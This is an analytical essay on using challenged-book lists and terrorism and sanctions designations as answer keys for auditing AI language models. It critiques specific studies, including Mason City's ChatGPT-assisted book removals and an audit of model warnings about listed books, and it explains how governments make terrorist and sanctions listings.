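Under Germany's Youth Protection Act, a federal panel examines works, usually at the request of a public authority, and lists those it considers harmful to children's development. A German listing therefore records an official judgment, while an American one may show only that somebody complained. German shops may not sell a listed work to minors, although adults can generally still buy it, and entries normally lapse after 25 years. A work's absence from the German list is also weak evidence that it is harmless, because the panel examines only a small part of what is published.

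### The Iowa district that asked ChatGPT

In 2023 the school district of Mason City, Iowa, used a ready-made list of challenged books together with a language model. Iowa's new law had given schools from late May to 1 July to comply, and Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent, told Fox News that the district could not read every book in nine school libraries and hundreds of classroom collections. It took four steps:

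1. Administrators compiled lists of books that people commonly challenge in school districts.
2. They dropped the books that people had challenged for reasons other than sexual content.
3. They kept those that the district's libraries owned, which left just over 40.
4. They asked ChatGPT about each one: "Does [book] contain a description of a sex act?"

ChatGPT answered yes for 19 books, including *Beloved*, *The Handmaid's Tale* and *The Color Purple*, and the district removed them. Exman said people still made the final decision. She planned to verify the answers with a website that catalogues objectionable passages, or by reading the books herself. A school librarian found nothing surprising on the final list.

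*School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (Popular Science, 2023) asked ChatGPT about the same 19 books, and ChatGPT classed only four as having explicit or sexual content. The magazine asked whether the books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", and a novel can describe a sex act briefly without being explicit, so both sets of answers could be partly right. ChatGPT's answers to repeated questions about *The Kite Runner* are better evidence that it is unreliable. It found little or no explicit sexual content in one answer, but said in another that the book describes a sexual assault.

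But the shortlist mattered more than the wording, because ChatGPT could flag only the books it was asked about. A novel with ten sex scenes would not have been flagged if it had no history of challenges. An opinion piece in The Intercept similarly argued that it was little surprise to find books about slavery and sexual autonomy among those selected, since campaigners had already tried to ban them. The 19 titles alone might suggest that ChatGPT was biased against Toni Morrison, but to test that, we would need its answers for a random sample of the district's other novels.

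The district based its shortlist on other communities' objections. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why This School District Used A.I* reports that it had searched back 20 years without finding a single formal challenge by a parent of one of its students. Under PEN America's definition, its 19 removals counted as new bans, so the next district to compile a list of commonly banned books would have found slightly more evidence against the same titles. In October 2026, Common Dreams quoted a warning that AI tools had in several cases recommended banning books because other places had banned them, "creating a snowball effect".

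### Asking models to justify a removal

The Iowa case helped inspire an early experiment by the Harvard Library Innovation Lab. The lab asked five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two sizes of Llama 2) to write a short justification for removing Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye* from a library's shelves as unsuitable for children. The novel was tenth on the association's list for 2010–2019. Each model answered 55 times at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the replies are. The researchers read all 275 answers.

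About 31% of the answers argued for removal without reservation. Another 44% argued for it with heavy hedging or proposed something milder, such as moving the book to another section. The larger Llama 2 model consistently refused. If it refused all 55 times, it accounted for about four in five refusals, and the other four models complied about 94% of the time. Temperature had no clear effect.

Small changes in wording affected whether the models complied. When the researchers left out the word "shelves", PaLM 2's safety filter blocked the request. When they replaced "children" with "minors", the smaller Llama 2 model refused most of the time. These models are long out of date, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current ones, but wording still matters. Stroshane (2026) makes this point in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections* by asking a chatbot for the educational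 merits of *All Boys Aren't Blue*, another frequently banned book, instead of for reasons to object to it.

A model that writes the justification doesn't necessarily favour the removal, since the prompt specified which side to take. The content of the arguments is more revealing. In one answer, PaLM 2 recommended removing *The Bluest Eye* and used as an argument that the association had named it one of the most frequently challenged books of 2020–2021, apparently a garbled reference to the decade list. The association publishes its lists to draw attention to censorship.

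The researchers chose *The Bluest Eye* partly because the models' training data was likely to cover the controversy over it. They did not try the same request with a comparable book that lacked that history, so we can't tell whether the models would have produced arguments just as readily against any serious novel about child abuse.

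## An audit built on a book list, examined step by step

The restricted-books study by Yu and colleagues uses 200 unlisted books as a comparison group for 200 listed ones. In February 2026, the researchers asked six models 17 questions about each book and collected 40,800 replies.

The listed books come from the American Library Association's annual top tens, its top 100s for 2000–2009 and 2010–2019, and individual challenge records for 2020–2023. The recorded reason for the challenge was sexual content for 40% of these books, LGBTQ+ themes for 25%, race for 20%, politics for 10% and religion for 5%. The unlisted books come from the literary canon and bestseller lists.

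Four of the questions are plain, such as a request for a plot summary. Seven mostly add a purpose or a role, such as asking whether the model would assign the book if it were a high-school teacher. The other six were meant to bring out as much caution as possible, and most involve a teenager.

Software then searched each reply for preset words and phrases. It counted a warning if the reply contained terms like "mature content" or "explicit", and a hesitation if it contained terms like "depends on" or "consider whether". It also recorded whether the reply mentioned sexual content, violence and five other topics.

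The researchers checked a random 10% of the labels by hand and agreed with the software 94% of the time, or 0.88 after correcting for chance. They state that their results describe controversy as Americans define it. They also say "restricted" instead of "banned", because many challenges fail. "Challenged" would have been even more accurate, since libraries removed or restricted just under 20% of the titles challenged between 2001 and 2020, according to the American Library Association's *The Book Report* (2026).

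### What the models did

The models almost never refused. The software found 30 refusals, or 0.07% of all replies. Of these, 27 concerned listed books and 3 concerned unlisted books. Even for listed books, the models refused only about once in 750 replies.

Yu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking, the practice of tricking a model past its refusals, gains essentially nothing for this kind of content. That is fair for these 17 questions, which ask for things like summaries, advice and lesson plans. But a model that discusses *Lolita* freely might still refuse to write a new scene for it, and the larger Llama 2 model refused to argue for removing *The Bluest Eye*. The hand check doesn't help much here, because a 10% sample would contain only about three refusals, too few to show how many polite ones the software missed.

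Warnings were common, and every model gave more of them about listed books:

| Model | Listed books (% with a warning) | Unlisted books (% with a warning) | Warning gap (points) | Hesitation gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9 | 32.6 | 15.3 | 2.3 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 51.9 | 39.1 | 12.8 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 30.1 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 36.3 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
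| Qwen-Plus | 42.0 | 32.6 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.7 | 29.3 | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| Average | 44.6 | 33.3 | 11.2 | 3.2 |

Differences in length are not much of a problem here, though they complicated Mahomed and colleagues' comparison of television scripts. Replies were 2,500 to 5,000 characters long, and the average lengths for listed and unlisted books differed by at most 227 characters.

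The researchers sort the models into three styles: direct warning, conditional hedging and moderate warning. The evidence for hedging is clear, since GPT-4o hesitated in 19.8% of its replies about listed books and no other model exceeded 12.8%. The distinction between the other two styles is much less clear. They class Claude as a direct warner, although it gave the fewest warnings and had the smallest gap. Even GPT-4o's hedging may be partly a verbal habit, because the phrase "it's important to note" counts as hesitation.

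Yu and colleagues also argue that a provider's home regulations don't explain the gap, because the two Chinese models behaved much like the American ones. But Americans objected to every book on the list, and Chinese regulators have no obvious reason to care whether a model warns parents about *The Perks of Being a Wallflower*. Books that China restricts would be a better test, and the researchers leave those for future work.

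### Does matching isolate the listing?

According to Yu and colleagues, matching the books by period and genre holds reading level, thematic complexity and cultural prominence constant, "isolating the effect of challenge status". But they estimate that about 65% of the listed books contain sexual content, compared with about 5% of the unlisted ones.

So the two groups differ greatly in the content people most often object to. Even a model with no training data about the association would warn more often about the listed group if it warned parents about sex scenes. A modest tendency to give such warnings could account for the whole 11.2-point gap. The study's limitations section lists the models' original training data and their later training on human feedback as possible causes, separately or together, but not the books themselves.

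The named examples also raise doubts about the matching by era. *Pride and Prejudice*, *Jane Eyre* and *Great Expectations* all came out before 1870, while the oldest of the 13 listed books the paper names is *Animal Farm*, from 1945. The association's lists contain few nineteenth-century novels to pair with them. The listed books that the paper names also include *Gender Queer*, a graphic memoir, and *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick. The other 381 titles may match better, but the paper doesn't print them or the pairs.

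The results for violence point the same way. Replies mentioned violence for 86.0% of the unlisted books and 76.0% of the listed ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the wars and revolutions in classics such as *War and Peace* and *Les Misérables*. That is plausible, but if the unlisted group contains many more historical epics, the groups aren't well matched by genre.

The paper also concludes that models take account of the purpose of violence, treating it as instructive in a classic. The mention rate can't show that, since it only records whether the topic came up. Testing the idea would require comparing how models describe a battle in Tolstoy with how they describe a similarly bloody scene in a recent thriller.

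### *The Kite Runner* and the other controls

One of the unlisted books is *The Kite Runner*, Khaled Hosseini's novel about Afghanistan. Yu and colleagues say in a footnote that a few school districts had challenged it, but that it "appears on no ALA Most Challenged list".

The book in fact appears on several lists. The annual lists on the American Library Association's page *Top 13 Most Challenged Books of 2022* rank it ninth in 2008, sixth in 2012, seventh in 2014 and fourth in 2017. It also ranks 50th in the association's top 100 for 2000–2009 and 11th in its top 100 for 2010–2019. The researchers drew their listed books partly from those two top 100s.

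The reasons changed from year to year. Objectors called the novel sexually explicit in 2008, and by 2017 some claimed it would "lead to terrorism". Banned Books Week's *Banned Spotlight* attributes some of the challenges to Islamophobia. The book drew 19 recorded challenges in 2025. That year the US Defense Department also removed it and nearly 600 other titles from the schools it runs for military families. A judge later ordered the department to return the books.

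The mistake hardly affects the results. *The Kite Runner* accounts for 102 of the 20,400 replies about unlisted books, so it can't have changed their warning rate by more than half a percentage point. Misclassifying challenged books as unlisted also probably makes the warning gap look smaller, so this kind of error works against the study's main finding. The mistake is still worrying because the researchers had specifically considered this book's status, and a text search of the lists would have settled it.

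The other named controls pass the same check. *Pride and Prejudice*, *Jane Eyre*, *Great Expectations*, *Life of Pi* and *The Book Thief* are not on any of the annual lists for 2001 to 2025, either of those two top 100s, or the American Library Association's top 100 for 1990 to 1999. *Jane Eyre* did enter PEN America's count, but months after the models gave their replies.

Of the 13 named listed books, all but *Animal Farm* appear on at least one annual or decade list. The notes on classics in the American Library Association's *Most Challenged Books* record several objections to *Animal Farm*, but the latest American one dates from 1987, when a Florida superintendent banned it from seven schools. The researchers may have found a newer case among the individual challenge records. If so, their listed group puts a book with a single recent complaint alongside *Gender Queer*, which topped the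 annual list three years in a row.

### A question that supplies its own answer

The warning gap ranged from −1.5 to 19.0 points across the 17 questions. It was statistically significant and in the expected direction for 15 of them.

The question with the largest gap asks the model to write a neutral library catalogue note explaining why the book "has been challenged or restricted in some places". For a listed book, this is a request for facts, and an accurate answer will often contain a warning word. In 2022, for example, all 13 of the association's most challenged books were listed as "claimed to be sexually explicit", among other reasons. If a model repeated those reasons word for word, every reply would be counted as a warning, even though the model was only reporting what other people had said.

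The question has a false premise when the book is unlisted. The best reply about *Great Expectations* is probably "I know of no notable challenge," which needs no warning words. We should therefore expect a large gap between listed and unlisted books from any model that can identify challenged books, whatever its attitude toward them.

A gap of 19 points looks small. Sexual content was the recorded reason for 40% of the listed books, so if models had repeated the reasons for those books and corrected the premise for unlisted ones, the gap should have been about 40 points or more. Perhaps the models accepted the premise and made up objections to unlisted books. The paper gives only the difference between the groups for each question, so we can't tell whether they did. Reading the replies could settle this, and a tendency to invent book challenges would be an interesting finding.

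Dropping the catalogue question would make little difference to the study's main result. The average gap would fall from 9.1 to 8.4 points. The question with the second-largest gap, 18.8 points, is a request for a lesson plan for 10th graders and doesn't mention controversy.

The gaps for the six models average 11.2 points, and the gaps for the 17 questions average 9.1. These averages should be equal because every model answered every question about every book, so at least one of the two sets of figures contains an error. By either average, the models warned more about listed books.

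The question with the smallest gap asks for a book's "most controversial or explicit scenes". Yu and colleagues think this wording triggered caution about every book. A simpler explanation is that replies repeated the question's words. A reply such as "The most explicit scene in *Jane Eyre* is a kiss" would count as a warning because it contains the word "explicit".

The researchers also report that models distinguish more sharply between listed and unlisted books when a parent asks about "my 14-year-old" (a gap of 13.5 points) than when the question mentions "a concerned parent" (9.7 points). But the first question also gives an exact age and asks what content the parent should know about, while the second asks for a balanced reply. Any of these differences could contribute to the larger gap. Changing only "my 14-year-old" to "a parent's 14-year-old" would test directly whether the personal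 wording matters.

### What a mention means

The software's topic counts have a similar weakness. Replies mentioned strong language for 54.9% of the unlisted books, a group that includes *Pride and Prejudice*, and for 49.1% of the listed ones. Yet offensive language was the second most common reason for challenges between 2000 and 2009, according to the association's figures. It came up in 1,291 of 5,099 challenges, about twice as often as violence.

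It is hard to believe that more than half of the replies about the unlisted books described swearing. Many of them probably said there was none. A parent who asks what to look out for in *Great Expectations* may well hear that it contains no strong language or sexual content, and a keyword search could count that as a mention of both. Yu and colleagues don't describe a rule for handling such denials.

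The hand check doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that people who apply the researchers' definitions usually agree with the software. If the definition of a mention includes denials, people and software can agree perfectly on a figure that is a poor measure of whether the model treats the book as containing the material.

### Do models exaggerate sexual content?

Replies mentioned sexual content for 87.5% of the listed books and 44.5% of the unlisted ones. Only about 65% of the listed books contain sexual content, so Yu and colleagues conclude that models associate restricted books with sex too readily.

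The idea comes from Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016). Their paper, *Stereotypes*, describes a stereotype as an exaggeration of a true difference. When people compare two groups, they put too much weight on the traits that are more common in one of them. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to politics in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*. They asked models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on survey scales, such as one running from public to private health insurance, and compared the answers with where the parties' own supporters had placed themselves. The models often exaggerated the parties' positions, and more than human respondents did.

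The books study measures exaggeration with a parameter called γ (gamma):

mention rate for listed books = (1 + γ) × 65% − γ × 5%

If γ is zero, the mention rate equals the true share of 65%. Each 0.1 increase in γ adds 6 percentage points. Claude's rate of about 78% gives a γ of 0.22, and GPT-4o's rate of about 97% gives 0.53. Yu and colleagues report that these values predict mention rates of about 78% and 97%, close to what they observed. But γ was calculated from those same observed rates, so the match isn't evidence for the theory.

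A bigger problem is that the calculation ignores the mention rate for unlisted books:

| | Listed books (%) | Unlisted books (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimated to contain sexual content | 65.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 |
| Replies that mention sexual content | 87.5 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Excess of replies over books | 22.5 | 39.5 | |

If models exaggerate the difference between the groups, they should mention sexual content too often for listed books and too rarely for unlisted ones. Jeoung, Wang and colleagues test for both effects in their politics study. In the book audit, the models mentioned sexual content too often for both groups, and the excess was larger for unlisted books. Applying the same formula to the unlisted group gives a γ of about −0.66, and a negative value means that models understate the difference. The gap between the groups was at most 52 points for all six models,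 below the estimated 60.

Within the listed group, models bring up sex more often than the books contain it. The comparison between the groups shows that models also do this with unlisted books. They may be quick to mention sexual content, even to say there is none, when a parent or teacher asks.

Neither comparison shows what happens with a listed book that contains no sex, which is where a stereotype would do most harm. The published figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that every reply about a book with sexual content mentioned it. Then the remaining mentions must concern books without any:

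- **Listed books:** 87.5 − 65 leaves 22.5 points of mentions, spread over the 35% of books without sexual content. That is a rate of 64%.
- **Unlisted books:** 44.5 − 5 leaves 39.5 points, spread over 95% of the books, which is a rate of 42%.

On these assumptions, when a book contains no sex, a model is considerably more likely to bring up sex if the book is listed than if it isn't. So Yu and colleagues may be right that models carry over an association from the group to the individual book, even though their parameter doesn't show it.

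The estimate is uncertain, however. The 65% and 5% come from challenge records and a reading of 40 books in each group, so 5% is two books. Sampling error could plausibly put the true shares as high as about 77% and 15%. The two rates would then be 46% and 35%, and half of the difference would disappear. Some of the mentions may also be accurate reports that objectors called a book explicit.

The results for LGBTQ+ themes fit the stereotype explanation less well. Replies mentioned these themes for 24.6% of the listed books and 1.0% of the unlisted ones, the largest ratio for any topic. Under Bordalo and colleagues' theory, models should exaggerate this trait most. But these themes were the recorded reason for challenging 25% of the listed books, almost exactly the mention rate. Since some of the other listed books probably have gay characters too, models may even mention the subject less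 often than it occurs.

### What the study establishes, and how to extend it

The study gives good evidence that these six models would discuss these books with almost anyone who asked, including someone who claimed to be 13. It also shows that they used warning language more often about the listed books. The size of that gap is less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the 40,800 replies concern only 400 books. But the direction was the same for all six models and for 16 of the 17 questions, and the known error in the control group probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

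That finding is useful to a librarian who wants to know whether patrons will get an answer, or to a publisher who suspects that chatbots discourage people from reading certain books. But neither can learn from it whether the models were reacting to a book's presence on the list or to its content.

The most valuable change would be to match the books by content. Readers who don't know which books are listed could record the sex, violence and swearing in all 400, along with each book's intended age group. The researchers could then compare *And Tango Makes Three* with an equally well-known picture book about a penguin family with a mother and a father. If models still warned more about *Tango*, sexual content could not be the reason. The researchers would then have to separate the effect of the challenges from that of the same-sex couple.

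Those records would also replace the rough estimates of 65% and 5% and show, for each book, whether a model had mentioned something that wasn't there. Asking a few librarians the same questions would add the human comparison that the politics study had. If librarians also bring up sexual content for 40% of books that have none, simply to reassure parents, the models' habit is less concerning.

The other improvements take less work, and most need no new replies from the models. The researchers could publish all 400 titles and search for each one in the association's lists and PEN America's index. They could report the warning rates for both groups on every question, and analyse separately the three questions that mention challenges or controversy. For a sample of replies, a person could record whether the model was giving its own warning, reporting someone else's objection, or saying there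 was nothing to worry about. A parent would interpret those three replies very differently, but a search for the word "explicit" could count them all as warnings.

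## Sanctions and terrorism lists as labels for bad actors

Before the US government puts a group on a terrorism list, officials must find that the group meets a legal test. A listing is therefore better evidence about the group than a challenge to a book is about the book. But as well as judging the group's conduct, officials must find that it threatens American security, foreign policy or economic interests, and that finding can change when foreign policy does.

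### How the United States makes a designation

The State Department has kept a list of foreign terrorist organisations since 1997. Section 219 of the Immigration and Nationality Act sets three legal tests for it:

1. The organisation is foreign.
2. It engages in terrorism, or has the capability and intent to do so.
3. Its terrorism threatens American nationals or the national security of the United States.

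The statute defines national security to include foreign relations and economic interests. The State Department's counterterrorism bureau prepares a file, which may contain classified evidence, and the Secretary of State decides whether to list the group after consulting the Attorney General and the Treasury Secretary. Knowingly giving a listed group material support is a crime.

A listed group can appeal to a federal court in Washington. The court will check whether the group is foreign and engages in terrorism, but it has held that the threat to national security is a political question that judges can't review.

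The Secretary of State may also decline to list a group that passes all three tests. The State Department did not put the Afghan Taliban on this list during the two decades American troops fought the group. The government imposed terrorism sanctions on the Taliban through the Treasury's list instead.

Most entries on the US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list begin with the president declaring an emergency over a threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. An executive order then sets out who can be listed, and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, investigates and adds names. It usually gives no warning, because that would give people time to move their money. Officials need only a reason to believe that someone meets the criteria, which is a much lower standard than a criminal court's.

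Each sanctions order has its own criteria. A man may be on the SDN list for financing bombings, and a company for working for a government the United States is trying to isolate. An auditor who labels both "bad actor" discards the legal ground for each listing, which is the most informative part of the record.

### The UN, EU and British lists

A committee of all 15 Security Council members decides by consensus who goes on the UN's list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State, so any member can block a new name. China kept Masood Azhar, the leader of the Pakistani militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, off the list for about a decade, until May 2019. He was absent because China objected, so his absence was not evidence that his conduct had been acceptable.

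The five permanent members' veto has a larger effect, because creating a new category of UN sanctions takes a Council resolution. The United States, the EU and Britain have each sanctioned more than a thousand people and companies over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the UN has sanctioned none because Russia could veto the resolution.

Names can also stay on the UN list for years after the person has died. The committee removed seven people in May 2026, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). The entries recorded six of them as dead or reportedly dead, including a Pakistani Taliban commander whose death in June 2018 had been confirmed. Such outdated entries hardly matter to a bank, but an audit that used the list to test how models treat current threats would include dead people among its examples.

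The EU copies the UN's al-Qaida list into its own law. It also keeps a separate terrorist list, on which member states must agree unanimously. Adding a group to that list normally requires an earlier decision by a national authority, such as a court or prosecutor.

Britain also has two kinds of list. The Foreign Office runs the sanctions list, while the Home Secretary can ban an organisation if they believe it is concerned in terrorism and Parliament approves. *Threat Perception, Policy Diffusion, and the Logic of Terrorist Group Designation* (El Masri and Phillips, 2021) quotes one of the Home Office's criteria as "the need to support other members of the international community". A British ban may therefore partly reflect an ally's wishes.

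### One group on five lists

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) is a Syrian Islamist group that grew out of al-Nusrah Front, al-Qaida's Syrian branch. It led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president. HTS then came off five lists, each on a different date.

The US State Department revoked Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham's designation as a terrorist organisation on 8 July 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, *US Revokes FTO Designation for Al-Qaida Affiliate in Syria*, 2025). The UN committee decided unanimously to remove the group and all its aliases from its sanctions list (Abdulghany, *Delisting "Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham" and "al-Nusra" from UN Sanctions*, 2026). The UK also removed the group (FCDO, *Sanctions Notice*, 2026), and a European Commission regulation (2026) deleted the EU entry. The US Treasury removed it last (Hürriyet Daily News, *US removes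 Syria from state sponsors of terrorism list*).

| List | Date of removal | Listed on 1 August 2025? | Listed on 1 April 2026? | Listed on 1 September 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign terrorist organisations | 8 July 2025 | No | No | No |
| UN al-Qaida and Islamic State list | 27 February 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| UK sanctions list | 2 March 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| EU al-Qaida and Islamic State list | 9 March 2026 | Yes | No | No |
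| US Treasury SDN list | 24 August 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose an auditor asks a model on 1 April 2026 whether HTS is a designated terrorist group. "No" is correct for the UN, the EU and the British sanctions list. In the United States, the answer depends on which department's list the auditor means. A "yes" could therefore reflect outdated information, or a current US listing that the answer key omits.

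The UN, British and EU removals came within ten days of each other because Britain and the EU were carrying out the UN's decision, so an auditor should count the three as one judgement.

American officials gave reasons that were mostly about Syria's future. The State Department linked the 2025 revocation to President Trump's policy of sanctions relief. In August 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the latest removals would encourage investment and stability (New Vision, *US removes Syria from state sponsor of terrorism list*, 2026). *U.S. Removes Syria From State Sponsor of Terrorism List* (Herrington, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio on giving Syrians "a path to prosperity".

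These can be good reasons for ending sanctions. HTS had also changed. It had announced that it was dissolving, and its leaders were running a government. But the facts of its attacks during the civil war did not change between 23 and 25 August 2026. A model that condemns those attacks should do so on both dates, however it describes the group's legal status.

The United States and the UN also removed the group and its members from their lists at different times. Washington took al-Sharaa off its terrorism blacklist in November 2025, nine months before the Treasury removed the group. The UN kept three men with ties to al-Nusrah Front on its list until 24 October 2026, almost eight months after it removed the group. Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026) reproduces their entries, which describe two as leaders and one as a fundraiser for an organisation marked "formerly listed". The UN committee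 removed the men after the country that had proposed listing them asked it to.

### Other listings that followed policy

Nelson Mandela is the usual example of a mistaken terrorist label, but accounts of his case often get the details wrong. The US government treated the African National Congress (ANC) as a terrorist organisation in the 1980s, and immigration law continued to restrict visits by its members after apartheid ended. Mandela, a former president and Nobel laureate, needed a special waiver to enter the United States until Congress changed the law in July 2008. The ANC was never on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, which began three years after the party took power. An auditor would therefore find Mandela's case in the old visa restrictions, not on that list.

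A peace agreement does not automatically remove a group from a terrorism list. In 2016, Colombia's president asked the United States to delist the FARC, the rebel group that was making peace with his government, but the group stayed on the list until December 2021 (Lee and Tominaga, 2024, *The Determinants of Terrorist Listing*). By then, its former fighters had a political party with seats in Colombia's Congress.

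The case of the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, shows that a government can delist a group without changing its opinion of the group. Phillips and El Masri recount in *How Do Governments Decide Which Groups Are “Terrorist Organizations”?* that the first Trump administration listed the Houthis on 19 January 2021 and the Biden administration removed them the next month. The new administration said it was worried about the listing's effect on aid to Yemen, but it still condemned the Houthis' conduct. The State Department put them back on the list in March 2025.

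Sanctions can also target people few auditors would choose as examples of bad actors. In February 2025, President Trump declared that the International Criminal Court's actions against the United States and Israel threatened American national security and foreign policy. The Treasury put the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on the SDN list and added several judges later that year. His predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, had been on the list from September 2020 until April 2021, when President Biden lifted the sanctions.

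The United States argues that the court has no authority over countries that never joined it. Someone can accept this argument without thinking that a judge who approved an arrest warrant is comparable to a drug trafficker. But an audit that used the whole SDN list as its key for "bad actor" would give both the same label and count a model's respectful description of the judge as an error.

### What predicts a designation

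In *Who Gets Designated a Terrorist and Why?* (2013), Colin Beck and Emily Miner compared the American, British and EU terrorism lists with data on militant groups and their attacks up to 2008. Groups were more likely to be listed if they had attacked aviation, attacked American or European allies, or had an Islamic ideology. The amount of terrorism they committed did not explain the listings, according to Pomona College Magazine's *Who Decides Who's a Terrorist?* (2015). Beck and Miner found no clear geopolitical interests behind the listings either.

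Beck's explanation is that officials rely on a few visible markers of threat. He told OUPblog that attacking aircraft signals capability, much as holding territory does. He also thinks most groups that ought to be listed are, and that the markers mainly affect marginal cases. If so, a listing is fairly good evidence that a group is violent, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it isn't.

El Masri and Phillips followed this up with data on 566 groups from 1970 to 2016. They used six lists, adding those of India, Pakistan and Russia to the original three. The United States had listed 71 of the groups at some point, but Russia had listed only 19.

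The researchers scored each group every year on how shocking its targets and methods were. The choice of target made no clear difference to whether a group was listed, though suicide attacks made a difference in some analyses. Islamist groups were consistently more likely to be listed, even after the researchers accounted for links to al-Qaida or Islamic State. For example, the United States listed the Iraqi Islamist group JRTN in 2015 but not the United Liberation Front of Asom, an Indian separatist group that the researchers describe as similarly active and that also attacks civilians.

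The result for severity is weaker than it sounds. On the three-point scale for methods, an assassination and a bombing that kills hundreds both get the top score. In the data, a group also counts as listed for every year it stays on a list, and its severity score is zero for any year without attacks. A group that commits atrocities, gets listed and then stops attacking will therefore count for years as evidence that listed groups aren't severe.

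The researchers also found that governments copy one another and that the American list has the most influence. The United States listed the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan separatist group, in 1997. Canada resisted listing them until 2006, and American pressure was critical to its decision. An auditor who requires three allied governments to agree may still be measuring mostly American judgments.

Lee and Tominaga give security threats a larger role. They collected the lists of 35 countries, covering 504 groups, and found that governments are more likely to list a group if it has attacked their domestic interests. Governments are also more likely to list a group that their allies have listed, even when it doesn't threaten them directly.

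The two later studies are consistent with each other if who the victims are matters more for listing than how brutal the attack is. A government lists the groups that threaten its own people or its allies, which is sensible counterterrorism policy. But if the lists were used to measure how bad a group is, the same bombing would be rated differently in Delhi and in Washington.

A group's political character may also affect whether it is listed. Chou's *Seen Like a State* (2016) proposed that the United States is less likely to list groups that resemble a state by being effective, representative and secular. Beck and Schoon report that the results supported this.

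Búzás and Meier report that no Western country put a white supremacist group on these lists until 2016, and that the United States listed its first, the Russian Imperial Movement, in April 2020. The American gap is partly due to the law. The State Department's list can include only foreign organisations, so a neo-Nazi group based in Ohio can't be on it even if it kills people.

### What happened when technology companies used the lists

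In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes, digital fingerprints that let one company recognise a copy of an image or video that another has removed. The next year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which took over the project. At first, members generally shared hashes only of material connected to people or groups on the UN's sanctions lists.

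The companies had good reasons for starting with the UN's list. They had different rules and users in almost every country, and the list had wider international support than any single government's. Using it also meant that their own staff didn't have to decide which armed movements were terrorists.

But the UN's list is mainly about al-Qaida, Islamic State and the Taliban, so the database had the same focus. In March 2019, a white supremacist who belonged to no listed group livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The forum then added a category for videos that attackers make of their own attacks, and in 2021 it announced that it would also cover attackers' manifestos and terrorist groups' branded publications. Western governments' lists contained few white supremacist groups, so switching to one of them would have done little to broaden the database's original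 focus.

Widening the database created a different problem. The UN's list is public, but outsiders can't inspect the hashes to see whether they include news footage or evidence of war crimes. Civil-liberties groups have objected to this secrecy. The forum responds that a match doesn't oblige any company to delete anything, because each member applies its own rules.

Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals relies more on American designations. It bans listed groups from the company's platforms and restricts what other users may say in their favour. A copy of the internal list leaked in October 2021 had about 4,000 names, nearly 1,000 of them from the US government's list of global terrorists. Critics pointed out that the terrorism section consisted largely of Muslim, Middle Eastern and South Asian names, while many American militias were in a category with looser rules.

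Meta said that it had to comply with American law and that publishing the list would create legal and security risks and help groups evade the rules. The legal reason is strong when a listed group wants an account but weaker when an ordinary user praises something the group has done, because American law generally protects such independent speech.

The effects are clearest where a listed group also governs. BSR, a consultancy that Meta hired to review its conduct during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content. BSR noted that Palestinians were more likely to break the policy because Hamas, a listed organisation, governed Gaza. Someone in Gaza who posted praise for a repaired water supply might be praising Hamas's administration. A model trained to reproduce Meta's past decisions could learn to treat that post as support for terrorism, even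 if its developers never looked at a sanctions list.

### The audits that exist

No published value audit appears to use a sanctions or terrorism list as its answer key. Research that uses sanctions data mostly tests abilities, such as matching names or clearing a bank's alerts under a set policy.

The closest value audits vary names or countries but don't consider whether they are on a sanctions or terrorism list. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (2026) used named politicians, countries and companies to collect 1.9 billion data points on how models treat them. Models favoured Western companies and wealthier countries, and they penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms. They still preferred the West when prompted in Russian or Chinese.

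In a contrast set of sanctioned and unsanctioned companies, many of the sanctioned ones will be Russian or Iranian, and some will make weapons. If the unsanctioned ones are well-known American firms, a model with no information about sanctions could still produce a large gap between the two groups. Comparing a sanctioned Russian bank with an unsanctioned Russian bank of similar size would remove much of this problem.

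*Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models hypothetical conflicts between countries, including possible violations of international law. Some tasks ask the model to defend the alleged aggressor. The researchers assign the countries their roles, so they know what each side did and don't have to rely on a government's view of who is at fault. They also test the effect of masking the countries' names, a method related to the name-swap audits that help separate memory from judgement.

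### What is in a merged sanctions database

An auditor who wants more than one list will probably use OpenSanctions' merged database. By November 2026, its broadest collection combined 487 sources. Its entries included 115 from the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, 68,720 from a register of French mayors, and 82,893 from a list of people and firms excluded from American federal health programmes. A random sample of the whole collection would contain far more mayors than terrorists.

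The politicians are easy to filter out, but the remaining sanctions lists contradict one another. One source has 2,140 entries from Russia's sanctions on American citizens, and another covers Iran's sanctions on British and American targets. If "bad actor" means anyone sanctioned by any government, the label will include both Russian officials sanctioned by the United States and American officials sanctioned by Russia.

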